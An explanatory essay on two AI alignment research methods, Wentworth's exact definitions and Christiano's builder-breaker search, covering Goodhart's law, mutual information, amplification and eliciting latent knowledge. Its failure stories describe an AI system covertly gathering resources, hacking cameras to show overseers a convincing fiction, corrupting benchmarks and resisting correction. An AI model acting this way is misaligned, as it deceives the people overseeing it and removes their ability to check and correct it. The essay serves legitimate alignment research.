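# Exact Definitions and Counterexample Search as Methods in AI Alignment Research

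## What problem are both methods meant to solve?

Exact definition and counterexample search are two research methods in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what their builders intend. Researchers seeking exact definitions want mathematical versions of concepts such as "optimizer" or "goal", precise enough that a powerful system cannot satisfy the definition while missing its point. Researchers searching for counterexamples propose a way to train an AI system, look for a plausible story in which that training ends badly, and revise the proposal. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has argued for exact definitions, which he calls "true names". Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), has described counterexample search, now called builder–breaker, as his own way of working. Both men worry that a scheme for aligning AI can look fine until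 a capable system searches hard for whatever the scheme rewards.

### Goodhart's law

Wentworth's *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022) begins with what he calls the obvious stupid idea for producing an aligned AI. People label plans, actions or outcomes as good or bad, and developers train the system to produce whatever gets the label "good". Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard technique for training chatbots, is one version. The label is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. It is a decent proxy in daily life, since most things that look good to a person would still look good after the person learned more about them.

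A measure can become a poor guide when somebody rewards high scores on it. Wentworth tells a story, which may not be true, about a Soviet nail factory. Planners rewarded the factory for the number of nails it made, and within a few years it was making huge numbers of tiny nails, closer to thumbtacks. When the planners rewarded total weight instead, it made nails like lumps of steel. Neither kind was much use for nailing things. Before the reward, the number of nails was presumably a fair guide to the usefulness of a factory's output, because nobody had a reason to make the nails small. The reward gave the managers a reason to consider every way of making a lot of nails, and making them tiny yields the most.

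Goodhart's law is the general principle that a proxy stops being a good one once people or machines optimize for it. How badly the proxy fails depends on optimization pressure, which is how strongly a process searches for whatever scores highest on a target. A cook who cares a little about how a burger looks probably still makes a decent burger, but in Wentworth's example, a cook who designs burgers for Instagram makes something elaborate that is awkward to eat and tastes mediocre. He expects the same effect from a powerful AI system trained to make things look good to humans, but with far more optimization behind it. The world he expects would look wonderful to the people providing the labels, but there would be nothing good behind the appearance.

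Labels are only one of the proxies. The trained system may also learn a goal that agrees with the labels during training but departs from them elsewhere. Wentworth compares this to human evolution, which selected for reproductive fitness but produced people who use condoms. Perfect labels would not fix this, because the system could still learn a goal that differs from them outside training.

### Why passing tests is not enough

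A bad label and a badly learned goal both produce results that look good at first glance, so ordinary testing gives little protection against either. A tester checks only a sample of situations, but a strong optimizer ends up in whichever situation scores highest, however rare it is.

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a numerical example of the difference in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue about computer security that he wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit he co-founded. A program that takes one kilobyte of input has 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, or roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰. Suppose that a googol of them (10¹⁰⁰) make the program misbehave. That is more bad inputs than there are atoms in the observable universe, yet a random input has only about one chance in 10²³⁰⁰ of being among them. Testing a billion random inputs a second until the universe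 ends would almost certainly miss them all. An attacker who understands the program may still find one, because the attacker doesn't choose inputs at random.

Yudkowsky adds that the adversary matters less than the fact that something is selecting for the rare bad cases. The argument therefore applies to AI systems as well as hackers, even if the AI systems wish nobody harm. Christiano's *My research methodology* (2021) gives an example. An AI system learns to predict what a set of cameras will show after each possible action. People rate the predicted videos, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the system then searches for plans whose videos should rate well. Some plans would covertly gather resources, hack the cameras and feed them a convincing fiction. The fiction can look much better than any real outcome, so a sufficiently thorough search will pick one of these plans.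 A weaker search over the same plans might have found only honest ones and passed every test. Christiano does not claim to know when, or whether, this would happen in practice, though he thinks it fairly likely eventually. For his purposes, the story only has to be consistent with what he knows about the world.

Testing is still useful. In a second dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), Yudkowsky grants that for much software the sensible plan is to ship it and fix bugs as they show up. That plan stops being sensible when a failure can destroy something important before anyone notices. Wentworth thinks powerful AI is such a case. He writes that researchers might stumble on an alignment technique that works, but they might also get it wrong and not find out until it was too late. Alignment researchers disagree about how closely a trained AI system resembles a program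 under attack, and much of the case for both methods depends on the answer.

### Security mindset and guarantees

If tests cannot settle whether a system is safe, people need some other reason to trust it. Yudkowsky's dialogues describe the habit of looking for one. He calls it security mindset, a term he takes from the security expert Bruce Schneier, and adds his own distinction between an easier and a harder part. The easier part is ordinary paranoia, the ability to imagine attacks and block them. The harder part is defending against mistakes in one's own assumptions.

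His example is a file of passwords. A programmer with ordinary paranoia encrypts the file and hides the key, then adds more keys until there are seven hidden in seven places. But the computer can still reconstruct the passwords, and an attacker who can read the disk directly will probably get all seven keys the same way. A programmer with the full security mindset stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled form that the computer can check against what a user types but cannot turn back into the password. The safety of the passwords then no longer depends on the assumption that nobody can read the file.

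On this view, one should judge a system by the argument for its safety, and that argument should rest on few assumptions, each stated plainly enough that a person can ask whether they believe it. A guarantee is an argument that a stated property holds whenever stated assumptions hold. The same dialogue contains the parts of a simple one. Yudkowsky wants the programmer to replace "nobody can guess the password" with the claims that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy and that no attacker gets more than a trillion tries. For a password picked at random, 50 bits means 2⁵⁰ equally likely possibilities, about 10¹⁵, so a trillion tries (10¹²) have roughly one chance in a thousand of hitting it. The limit on tries rests on three plainer assumptions: the system rejects attempts less than a second apart, the attacker keeps going for less than a month, and the attacker opens fewer than 300,000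 connections at once. A month has about 2.6 million seconds, which makes fewer than 800 billion tries if the one-second rule applies to each connection. The conclusion holds as long as the assumptions do, however clever the guesser is. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who reads the password out of the computer's memory while the user is logging in.

Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky expects anything like this for a whole AI system in the real world, with every assumption known to be true. Christiano writes that he doesn't expect a literal proof of safety. At best, he hopes for convincing arguments and some years in which people try and fail to find a plausible way the scheme could go wrong.

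### The two methods in outline

Wentworth's answer to Goodhart's law is to replace the proxy with a true name, or exact definition, which is a mathematical formulation of an intuitive concept that keeps working as intended under strong optimization. His usual example comes from secure electronics. An attacker may extract secrets from a radio leak that has zero correlation with a device's internal signals, but can learn nothing about them from a leak that has zero mutual information with them. For alignment, he would like an exact definition of human values, or at least a reliable way to point at them. He would also like exact definitions of "optimizer" and "goal", so that researchers could inspect a trained system for goals that nobody intended. The search soon leads to more basic concepts, such as abstraction and world models, and can look like philosophy from outside. Wentworth concedes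 that finding such formulations is a rare skill, but he proposes tests for recognizing one.

In the builder–breaker method, a Builder proposes a way to train an AI system, and a Breaker looks for a failure story, a plausible and increasingly detailed account of how the scheme leads to a bad outcome, such as the story about the hacked cameras. If the story remains plausible, the Builder changes the scheme or starts again. One person can play both parts, as Christiano often does. He uses a worst-case standard, under which a scheme must work in every plausible situation, however improbable. He therefore rejects a scheme after one good counterexample, meaning a case that meets the scheme's stated conditions but lacks the property the scheme should secure. The method appeals to him partly because it is fast, since he often finds it easier to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to work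 out how it would behave in practice. In 2021 he estimated a 25 to 50 percent chance of finding a scheme that survives this process.

### Chronology

In 2018, a year after his security dialogues, Yudkowsky published another dialogue, *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, on MIRI's site. He wrote it to answer people who could not see what the institute's abstract mathematics had to do with real AI systems. It takes place in a world that has aeroplanes but lacks Newtonian mechanics and calculus. Alfonso proposes to reach the Moon by pointing a spaceplane at it and steering along the way. Beth replies that nobody knows how to plot any path from the Earth to the Moon. Her own institute studies how to fire a cannonball so that it circles a perfectly spherical, airless Earth forever. She knows that real rockets won't come out of cannons, but she argues that anyone who could plan a Moon landing would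 find the cannonball problem easy, so it is alarming that nobody can solve it.

The analogy persuades partly because readers know that celestial mechanics turned out to have a compact mathematical theory. Whether alignment has one is an open question. But Beth also gives a reason for working with simple, exact models that does not depend on this history. In a shared framework, one person can claim that a design does one thing in a certain scenario, and another can show that it does something else. Designers who offer an enormous flowchart of gears and rudders just answer every objection with "my rocket won't do that". So in this early defence of foundational theory, precision is valuable partly because it lets people find counterexamples.

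MIRI's *2018 update our new research directions*, published on 22 November 2018 under Nate Soares's byline, calls this aim deconfusion, which means making it possible to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Soares recalls being confused at ten about what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of "8 plus infinity equals infinity". He says the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused, but that he could think clearly about infinity at twenty because later mathematicians had worked out the concepts and passed them on. He thinks people are still confused in this way about "optimization" and "aiming". For instance, people feel that a Go program poses no danger of taking over the world because it reasons only about a Go board, but Soares could not say exactly what it would mean for a system to reason about the real world instead. He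 argues that the more powerful the optimization, the more precisely researchers need to aim it, and that "precisely naming a problem is half the battle". He acknowledges that the evidence of progress consisted mostly of abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations of what the new understanding allowed anyone to do.

Christiano's account of his methodology followed in 2021. That December, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for ARC, took up the camera problem, in which a model that predicts the future may in some sense "know" about tampering that the videos do not show. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting such a model to report what it knows, including what its overseers cannot check. The report presents the research as a game between a builder and a breaker, and ARC recommended it as the clearest way to understand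 its methodology.

Wentworth's essay on true names came out early in 2022. On 29 September that year, Abram Demski, known for his work on MIRI's foundational agenda, published *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, which compares a "Paul-ish" approach with a "MIRI-ish" one and suggests that they could be parts of a single process.

It is not obvious that he is right. Months spent defining "optimizer" are not spent on training schemes, and a researcher who keeps finding failure stories without settling what an optimizer is may reasonably ask what a definition would add. But a Breaker has to be able to recognize a failure, which is harder when a scheme promises something about what a model "knows". People can also try to break a proposed definition. Do the two methods compete, or does each need the other?

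## How does the search for exact definitions work?

The search starts from an alignment scheme that somebody expects to fail. Wentworth takes training a system on human labels, looks for the concept that this scheme replaces with a proxy, and tries to define that concept mathematically. The attempt usually reveals other concepts that nobody has properly defined, and he repeats the process on those.

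### From a scheme to its parts

For the labels, the missing concept is human values, or a pointer that would let a system work them out without anyone listing them. *Why Agent Foundations?* also suggests substitutes such as "do what I mean" or corrigibility, which is roughly a system's willingness to let people correct it.

Wentworth hopes that definitions of "optimizer" and "goal" will apply to both people and neural networks. A method that finds the goals inside a trained network might then also find those inside a person, giving researchers their pointer to human values.

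He expects researchers to arrive at the same, more basic concepts no matter which concept they start with. His list includes optimization, goals, world models, abstraction, counterfactuals (what would have happened if an agent had acted differently) and embeddedness (an agent being part of the world it reasons about).

A reader of the essay asked why a search for human values should lead to abstraction, when ethics seems the more obvious place to look. Wentworth replied with an imaginary conversation. A philosopher says that Alice and Bob both want an apple, and an alignment researcher interrupts to ask what "wanting" is. The philosopher suggests a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes. The researcher thinks this is dubious but roughly right, and takes it to mean that Alice and Bob will accept trades that get them the apple and refuse trades that lose it. The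 philosopher objects that wanting is more than behaviour, but lets it pass.

Then the researcher tries to program the example and needs to know what the utility function takes as inputs. In the standard theory, the inputs are random variables in Alice's world model, a probability distribution that she updates as she learns things. But a variable doesn't refer to an apple just because it is named "apple". The researcher needs to know how the variable corresponds to an actual apple, since Alice wants a thing in the world rather than a pattern in her senses. The researcher also needs to know what an actual apple is, which is a question about abstraction because an apple is a great many atoms that people treat as one object.

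A definition that is good enough for a philosopher can be a bad goal for a capable AI system, which is why the researcher asks for detail that some people might find pedantic. A programmer could represent the apple as an object with one property, its owner, and set Alice's utility to 1 when she is the owner and 0 otherwise. That may be all the philosopher needs for a question about how to share apples. It would be a bad goal for the AI system because the easiest way to get a 1 may be to change the entry that records the owner. Christiano's hacked cameras are a larger version of the same failure.

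### Zero correlation and zero mutual information

Wentworth's example of the radio leak shows what a successful search produces. The engineers who design the device begin by requiring zero correlation between its emissions and its internal signals. The correlation of two random quantities X and Y is

corr(X, Y) = (E[XY] − E[X]E[Y]) / (σ_X σ_Y)

where E means the average value and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Correlation measures how well a straight line describes the relation between X and Y. It can be zero even when some other curve describes the relation perfectly.

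Suppose that the internal signal X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and that the device emits Y = X². X and XY = X³ both average zero, so the correlation between X and Y is exactly zero. But an attacker who knows how the device works can still use Y to guess X. If Y is 0, X must be 0. If Y is 1, X is either −1 or 1, and the attacker has an even chance of guessing which. The emission therefore raises the attacker's chance of guessing X from one third to two thirds.

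In Wentworth's version of the story, the adversary breaks the device with fourth-order statistics, which are averages of products of four signal values. They would work here too, because the average of X²Y² is 2/3, but would be 4/9 if the signals were independent.

Mutual information is the quantity that the engineers needed. It is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. The fraction compares how often a pair occurs with how often it would occur if X and Y had nothing to do with each other. Only three pairs can occur in the example.

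| x | y | p(x, y) | p(x) p(y) | Ratio | log₂ of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 1.5 | 0.585 |
| 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 3 | 1.585 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 1.5 | 0.585 |

Each pair has probability 1/3, so the mutual information is the average of the last column, 0.918 bits. The signal X contains 1.585 bits, so a device with zero correlation reveals more than half of the information in X.

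The mutual information between X and Y is zero only if p(x, y) = p(x)p(y) for every pair. Receiving Y then leaves the probability of every value of X unchanged. An attacker can use any rule to turn Y into a guess about X, with any amount of computing power, and still do no better than someone who never received Y. Because this holds for every such rule, more optimization doesn't weaken the argument. The argument covers only what Y reveals on its own, not what an attacker could learn by combining Y with another leak.

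Whether this definition is the right one also depends on its purpose. A device could emit a scrambled version of its signal that no practical computer can unscramble, and the mutual information could still be as high as possible, because it measures what somebody with unlimited computing power could learn. A defender can accept an overestimate, but mutual information would be a poor choice for measuring how much a reader will learn from a message.

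People sometimes arrive at a robust design without the mathematics. The one-time pad encrypts a message by combining it with a random key of the same length, and Wentworth says it was obviously secure long before anyone could prove it. But he adds that people repeatedly got encryption wrong, often disastrously, because it is hard to see which parts of a design its safety depends on. A one-time pad key, for example, can't safely be reused, because an eavesdropper can cancel it out by combining two messages encrypted with it. This requirement is explicit in the proof, which assumes a fresh random key for each message.

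### Generalization and approximation

A commenter, TLW, objected that the engineers can never have what Wentworth promises them, because no physical device has exactly zero mutual information with its emissions, and nobody could confirm it if one did. Suppose somebody flips two fair coins three times each, and both come up heads, heads, tails. The coins are unrelated, but calculating their mutual information from these flips alone gives 0.918 bits (the match with the earlier figure is a coincidence). If every real version of a true name is slightly inexact, perhaps a strong optimizer will always find the discrepancy.

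Wentworth replied that Goodhart problems are about generalization, not approximation. A small error does little harm if it stays small everywhere. Let u(x) be the true utility of an option x and v(x) its score on the proxy, and suppose that the two never differ by more than ε. Let a be the option with the highest proxy score and b the option with the highest true utility. Then

u(a) ≥ v(a) − ε ≥ v(b) − ε ≥ u(b) − 2ε.

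The first step holds because the proxy overrates a by at most ε, the second because a has the highest proxy score, and the third because the proxy underrates b by at most ε. Choosing by the proxy therefore loses at most 2ε. If ε is 1 on a 100-point scale, the worst case is one where the best option is worth 90 and another is worth 88, but both score 89. The optimizer may then pick the second and lose two points. The 2ε limit is the same whether the optimizer searches ten options or 10¹⁰⁰.

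Now suppose that the proxy is accurate to within one point on 999,999 plans out of a million, and that none of these scores above 95. The last plan is worthless, but it fools the cameras and scores 100. The average error is still only about a point. A tester who samples a thousand plans at random has one chance in a thousand of finding the bad plan, but an optimizer that searches all of them will always choose it. Wentworth thinks that real Goodhart problems are like this, with a proxy that works within some region and an optimizer that leaves it. Quantilizers are an attempt to limit this kind of damage by picking at random among the better options instead of taking the top one.

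The bound is correct, but it depends on a claim about every option, including those nobody has thought of. Random testing cannot establish such a claim, for the same reason that it misses Yudkowsky's rare bad inputs. TLW similarly argued about the radio that a finite set of measurements doesn't give even an approximate value for mutual information with a known margin of error. One reply is that engineers don't have to rely on measurement to make something safe, just as programmers write software that avoids infinite loops even though no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. TLW thought the comparison was unfair because a programmer can read the whole program, while nobody has that kind of access to a physical object.

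Engineers seem to be somewhere in between. They know a good deal about how metal blocks radio waves, and they can make the shielding thicker. They also don't have to reduce the leak to zero. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, a leak of I bits improves the attacker's chance of guessing the secret by at most √(I ln 2 / 2). For a millionth of a bit, that is about 0.0006. The attacker may record a million such leaks, so the engineers have to limit the total. They may also have overlooked an output, such as the device's vibrations or a magnetic link between two parts. They can use the definition of mutual information to decide what to check about an output they know of, but not to find every output.

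### How to recognize a true name

In his reply to TLW, Wentworth also explains that if Goodhart's law is a failure to generalize, a true name is a formulation that keeps working in new situations. He says that true names are in some sense the easiest things to find, because they show up in so many places. A researcher should be able to study many different instances of a concept and extract the same formulation from each. This is one reason to study agents that look nothing like AI systems. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Filan (2022) interviewed him about agency in *E. coli* bacteria and financial markets. A definition of agency derived from both is more likely to be right than one that fits only neural networks.

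A definition can fit familiar examples and still be wrong. For example, someone might define gaining information about a hypothesis as an increase in its probability. This fits memorizing facts for a history class and hearing a friend's address. But a person who hears that the friend has moved away also gains information, even though the hypothesis that the friend lives at the old address becomes less probable. So a researcher has to use examples to find a formula and then check what the formula implies. If several different formulas fit the intuitions, there is little reason to expect an arbitrary choice among them to fit the next case.

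Wentworth's second test is whether the candidate has robust relations with other concepts. He asks readers to imagine looking for the true name of force in 1665, when people understood force only as a feeling of being pushed or pulled. Everyday experience suggests that heavier objects need a harder push and that a harder push makes things speed up faster. By then people more or less had the true name of mass, but they still had to work out acceleration. They could have measured force by how far it stretches a spring, but it was unclear why that measure should apply to anything other than springs. Wentworth trusts the modern concept mainly because force equals mass times acceleration in an enormous range of experiments.

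This also explains why the search spreads from one concept to several. A researcher who worked on force alone would have had nothing to check the definition against. Known relations also help researchers find the next definition. Heat, for example, was much easier to define once people had a definition of temperature. For mathematical concepts such as probability, the relations come mostly from proofs, ideally supported by experiments.

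Wentworth's "acid test" for a definition is to prove, both mathematically and empirically, that whatever satisfies it also has the other properties people expect of the concept. Mutual information passes the mathematical part of this test for secrecy, because a short proof shows that, as people expect, an attacker learns nothing from a signal that contains no information about the secret. The proof's assumptions are explicit, so engineers know when they can rely on it.

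Neither ordinary mathematics nor ordinary science is enough on its own to find exact definitions, so researchers need parts of both. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) describes the classical picture of each. In science, any model that matches the observations is a candidate theory, and successful predictions of new observations validate it. In mathematics, people derive theorems from axioms, which don't have to reflect anything in reality. Altair says his own work on agency doesn't really fit either picture, and he thinks this is one reason many people don't see the point of it.

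Rigour alone doesn't help in choosing a definition. Zero correlation is rigorous, but it was the wrong requirement. Early calculus relied on infinitely small quantities that had no rigorous foundation at the time, yet they matched people's intuitions about change, and mathematicians used them successfully on many new problems.

### Do useful definitions exist?

The tests assume that an exact definition, or "true name", exists, which one commenter doubted. The commenter pointed out that the Standard Model covers all the physics that matters for protein folding, but scientists still needed AlphaFold, a neural network, to predict the folded shapes. MIRI's work on "tiling agents" defines agents that build successors, but in terms of what they can prove about those successors, which the commenter said isn't what anyone cares about. The commenter also suggested that some things, such as crabs and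 ghosts, may have no good true name.

In reply to a similar question, Wentworth listed concepts that were once vague intuitions, such as temperature, pressure, electric charge, probability and causality. Physicists now measure the physical ones with instruments, and mathematicians have robust formulations of the others. Another commenter pointed out that subjects tend to look messy before anyone has a theory of them, and that much of Newton's early writing on optics is just a list of facts he had noticed. On this view, much of the work is choosing what to define. "Crab" may be a bad choice, but there might be a good definition of how crab-like things use abstractions to pursue their goals.

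These replies show that a messy appearance is weak evidence against a clean definition, but not how often the search succeeds. Concepts that people failed to pin down have no units or measuring instruments, so people don't think of them when listing examples. The protein example is also still a valid objection, because people may find an exact theory of agency and still have most of the work left to do in connecting it to a real neural network.

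Another reader asked why alignment needs true names when the rest of AI research progresses without them. Engineers talk about "agents", "actions" and "rewards", and they improve AI systems without settling what these words mean. Wentworth had already argued in his essay that people who get alignment wrong by accident may not find out in time. This argument's strength depends on how hard alignment is. If ordinary training produces well-behaved systems, nobody needs true names. If the problem is moderately hard, better supervision may be enough. The case for foundational work is strongest if alignment is extremely hard, and nobody knows how hard it is.

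### Is the pointer to human values messy?

Charlie Steiner, who has written at length on Goodhart's law, accepted that researchers will need some clean concepts but doubted that human values would be one of them. He thought even the pointer to those values would be messy. He draws a thoroughly messy line between the intuitions he regards as his "real values" and those he regards as mere "biases".

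Wentworth says the economic value of a nail is fairly complicated, but people have a good pointer to it in competitive markets and reputation systems, which have clean mathematical descriptions. He thinks most people before the middle of the twentieth century would have expected markets to be inherently messy. He says he made the same mistake as a student of systems biology. He argued with his adviser that some of their research goals were unrealistic because biology was too messy, but he now thinks the mess was in his own understanding.

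Steiner answered that a nail factory's revenue tracks the quality of its nails only in a world much like ours, and stops doing so if the owner is too clever or the economy too irrational. Wentworth said that his pointer was the whole market with its reputation system, not the revenue of one factory. He argued that because economists have a formal theory of markets, people know when the pointer will fail, such as when an owner is smart enough to get around the market.

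That is an advantage over a proxy that fails without warning. But a highly capable AI system resembles an owner smart enough to get around the market. The nail market therefore shows that something messy can have a clean pointer, but not that such a pointer keeps working under the kind of optimization for which Wentworth wants true names.

Wentworth would take a long record of smart people failing to find a clean definition, despite strong incentives, as evidence that a subject really is messy. He doesn't think that record exists yet, because few people are skilled at finding such definitions. His examples of people who are include Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, and Judea Pearl, known for his work on causality. Another reader worried that this makes the claim hard to test, since Wentworth can blame any apparent mess on a bad choice of concepts.

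Wentworth also argues, though he calls the argument debatable, that a truly messy world is impossible. Suppose that any butterfly could change a hurricane's course by flapping its wings. Then a forecaster who has measured a million flaps but missed a few dozen knows almost nothing about where the hurricane will go. The best model of the flaps is pure noise, which has a simple mathematical description. Wentworth suggests that anything without simple structure will likewise turn out to be noise. Steiner replied that when he calls his room messy, he doesn't mean that its atoms are arranged at random. The room has structure, but people find it hard to use. The argument also looks weaker for optimizers, which may produce small variations that add up where random ones would cancel.

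Steiner illustrated the disagreement with a string of a billion bits that compresses to a hundred million, and Wentworth accepted the picture as basically correct. If Wentworth is right, a few simple patterns explain most of the string, and the rest of the compressed version is noise. If the world is a total mess, simple rules explain little, and much of the compressed version consists of large interlocking programs whose output would change completely if a few bits flipped. Wentworth's question is whether people find such structure hard to use because they haven't worked it out yet or because human brains can't handle it.

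Another commenter sided with Steiner for a different reason. He expected that people would eventually be able to write down the learning process in the brain that produces a person's preferences, and he could easily point to his own preferences by saying "my preferences right now". But he argued that an AI system shouldn't simply maximize them, because they are partly inconsistent, make no sense in unfamiliar situations, and might even involve things that don't exist, such as ghosts. The system also can't aim for whatever he would endorse afterwards, because brainwashing him would then count as a success. He considered what it should do instead a moral question, and thought the answer could easily be messy.

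I find no reply from Wentworth that meets this point directly.

The nail market doesn't show which of people's wants an AI system should act on, because buyers already know what they want from a nail. An exact account of how people come to want things would also leave that question open.

### Is precision the point?

The essay originally described a true name as a sufficiently "precise" formulation. One commenter, who mostly agreed with the essay, thought "precise" was the wrong word because precision is in one sense the opposite of generality, and true names are very general. Robustness to optimization seemed closer, but the commenter thought it was a consequence of having a true name rather than a definition of one, just as being hard to push is a consequence of inertia rather than its true name.

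Wentworth changed "precise" to "robust". He also agreed that robustness to optimization is not the true name of true names, though he thought it might be a sufficient condition. The phrase "exact definition" needs the same caution, because zero correlation is exact but isn't a true name. Researchers therefore have tests for true names but no true name for the concept itself, and they can only test candidates that someone has already proposed.

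## How does the builder–breaker method work?

Unlike Wentworth, who starts with a concept, Christiano starts with an algorithm for training AI systems. He asks how it could lead to what *My research methodology* calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI system strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Preventing this is a much smaller goal than defining human values. A system that often misunderstood its users would be a nuisance but not egregiously misaligned.

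Christiano also rejects an algorithm if it is uncompetitive, meaning that developers would have to accept a much costlier or less capable system to get a safe one. Without this condition, the Builder could win by proposing that nobody build powerful AI. In a December 2021 interview, Christiano told Filan that some researchers worry less about this because they expect developers to accept a slightly slower or dumber system rather than risk destroying the world, but Christiano doesn't want to depend on that.

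### The procedure

A round of the method goes roughly like this:

1. Propose an algorithm for training an AI system.
2. Tell a story in which the algorithm produces a system that is egregiously misaligned or uncompetitive.
3. Add detail until the story either still seems plausible or contradicts itself or something known about the world.
4. If the story survives, change or replace the algorithm and return to step 2. If it doesn't, look for another story.
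5. If every algorithm looks doomed and no new ideas come, examine the old stories more closely. Some may depend on a possibility that an explicit assumption about the world would exclude.

Christiano told Filan that he usually starts a story by sketching a short program that a neural network might be running and describing a world in which that program does well in training. He leaves question marks in the program where he thinks somebody could fill in the missing parts. He then adds an assumption about stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network to reduce its errors. Often he assumes that it could find the simplest program that reaches a given level of error. Next he reduces the story to the simplest conditions that still end in disaster, and he looks for an algorithm that handles that case alone. One algorithm will eventually have to handle all the cases,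 but in 2021 he treated that step as mostly a formality and usually went back to looking for the next story.

The algorithms start out vague too. If Christiano can't break a whole class of algorithms at once, he fills in the details of one, which makes it easier to break. For example, a plan for AI assistants to check each other's work may go unbroken for a while only because nobody has said how to train the assistants.

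His example of an assumption about the world is the "strategy stealing assumption", which is roughly that people with aligned AI can copy whatever strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain lasting influence. Once he adopts it, he rejects any story that violates it.

An assumption can also hide the difficulty. Christiano told Filan that he prefers assumptions about the environment, such as that no single decision can do catastrophic damage. If he assumed instead that a system would adopt whatever objective its developers trained it on, he would probably end up with algorithms that relied mainly on that assumption. One commenter thought that alignment researchers are far too reluctant to add assumptions. The commenter had designed an agent with safety interlocks and wanted to assume that its predictive model was very unlikely to make the error that would lead the agent to remove them. Experiments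 might support this assumption, but it is about what the agent learns, and Christiano distrusts assumptions of that kind.

### First round: human feedback

Christiano tests the first failure story, the one about the hacked cameras, by making it concrete. The system might change some configuration files in a way that opens a security hole nobody understands, then send an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. If the developers wanted it to design a computing cluster, the attacker could corrupt the benchmarks they use to measure the cluster's performance. Christiano can also specify the algorithm, including how it searches for plans and what share of the budget goes to human ratings. These details don't have to be right. He adds them to find out whether the abstract story contains a hidden contradiction, or implies something odd about the world that people might be willing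 to rule out by assumption.

One part of the story is hard to make concrete because people can't describe a plan they can't understand. A reader got around this by replacing the people with goblins. The goblins build an AI system as smart as a human and reward it for assembling furniture. They lose track of objects they can't see, so the system turns off its cameras, drags in finished furniture from the office next door, and collects the reward. The goblins conclude that it makes furniture by magic, and they keep restocking the other office without knowing why its furniture disappears. A human reader can follow the trick and see why the goblins can't catch it by watching the videos.

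### Second round: iterated amplification

An obvious fix is to give the raters AI assistants that point out consequences they missed. In iterated amplification, a person with assistants supervises the training of a more capable system, which then becomes an assistant for the next stage. Debate, in which AI systems argue about the right answer, is a related scheme.

Christiano told Filan that this whole family of training methods has a limit. The hardest task that the final system performs has to be divided into easier tasks for earlier systems, and eventually into tasks that a person can do alone. Searching for a good answer can be divided this way, because a large enough crowd can try everything if its members recognize a good answer. But finding the height of the Eiffel Tower can't, because somebody has to go and look. A neural network picks up many such facts from its training data, and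 it may learn the height without learning how anyone could find it out.

In the failure story, an AI system learns from a huge number of videos, and gradient descent searches many possible models of physics before settling on one. This search takes far more computation than the finished system can do when it answers a question, and it produces too many intermediate results for the system to store. The assistants therefore can't retrace the work that would justify the model. But the model is valuable because it can predict events that no camera shows, such as what code a computer is running, and these predictions have no close substitute.

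The developers can refuse to use a model they can't check, but then they fall behind competitors who use it. If they trust the model, their system may find a plan in which computers outside the cameras' view hack the cameras. The assistants can't tell them what those computers are doing, so the developers have the same problem as in the first story.

In the comments on *My research methodology*, alignment researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that people were already raising this worry around 2016, asking how amplification could translate between two languages if everyone involved knew only one of them. Christiano replied that he could probably always have told a failure story about amplification. Until mid-2017, he still thought something like it might work without many big changes, but by early 2018 he had concluded that it needed fundamentally new ingredients. He was also doing more applied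 work in those years. The rule is to reject an algorithm after one good failure story, but the loop can be much slower in practice, partly because, as Christiano says, there is no clean line between changing an algorithm and replacing it.

### Third round: imitative generalization

Imitative generalization is meant to give people the knowledge that amplification can't reach. Christiano described it to Filan as a search for a reference manual. Gradient descent, which ordinarily adjusts a neural network until it makes good predictions, instead adjusts the manual until people who trust it make good predictions. The manual could simply list the height of the Eiffel Tower, for example. Christiano hopes that people who understand the manual could also use it to work out whether someone is hacking the cameras.

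A simple version would look for the manual z that maximizes

log₂ P(z) + log₂ P(D | z)

where P(z) is how probable people find the manual's claims before they see the data D, and P(D | z) is the probability they give to the data when they use the manual. The first term penalizes far-fetched or unnecessary claims, and the second rewards good predictions.

Christiano's story against this scheme begins with a system that models the world atom by atom. It predicts what people do by simulating their atoms, without a separate concept of a person. The videos it has to predict are files on a computer, which is also made of atoms, so the system learns to read the files directly from the simulation. A manual containing the atomic facts and this reading procedure is enough to predict every video.

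Suppose someone adds a dictionary explaining which arrangements of atoms are people, and its claims have a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ given the rest of the manual. The first term falls by 1,000, but the second doesn't change, because the manual predicts the videos equally well without the dictionary. The search therefore leaves the dictionary out. People with the winning manual can locate the atoms but can't tell which of them make up people, and they still can't tell whether a cheerful video is true.

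Looking more closely, Christiano found this story inconsistent. The computer running the simulation is part of the world it simulates, and no computer can simulate itself in that much detail. A real system would have to model some parts of the world roughly, at a high level.

He then repaired the story by supposing that the system's concepts were still lower-level than human ones, or were simple but alien. A dictionary between the two sets of concepts would again worsen the first term without improving the second. The atoms had made the story easy to tell, but the mismatch between concepts was enough to cause the failure. Christiano decided that the repaired story could probably happen, so he went back to improving or replacing the scheme. Later that year, he and his colleagues made a mismatch of this kind central to their report on ELK.

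One reader asked why the people wouldn't notice that their manual leaves out the things they care about and tell the system to search again. A possible answer, based on the dilemma from the second round, is that they could reject the manual, but another search with the same scoring rule would favour the same kind of manual, and their competitors could keep using the atomic model without understanding it.

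A written manual may be too limited. Christiano told Filan that a neural network can use a billion numbers to describe a simulation, but a manual containing a billion numbers would be much harder to search for. Networks also learn things that are more like skills, such as recognizing that a particular curve in an image often belongs to a book, and writing these out in words takes far more space.

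### Why study the worst case?

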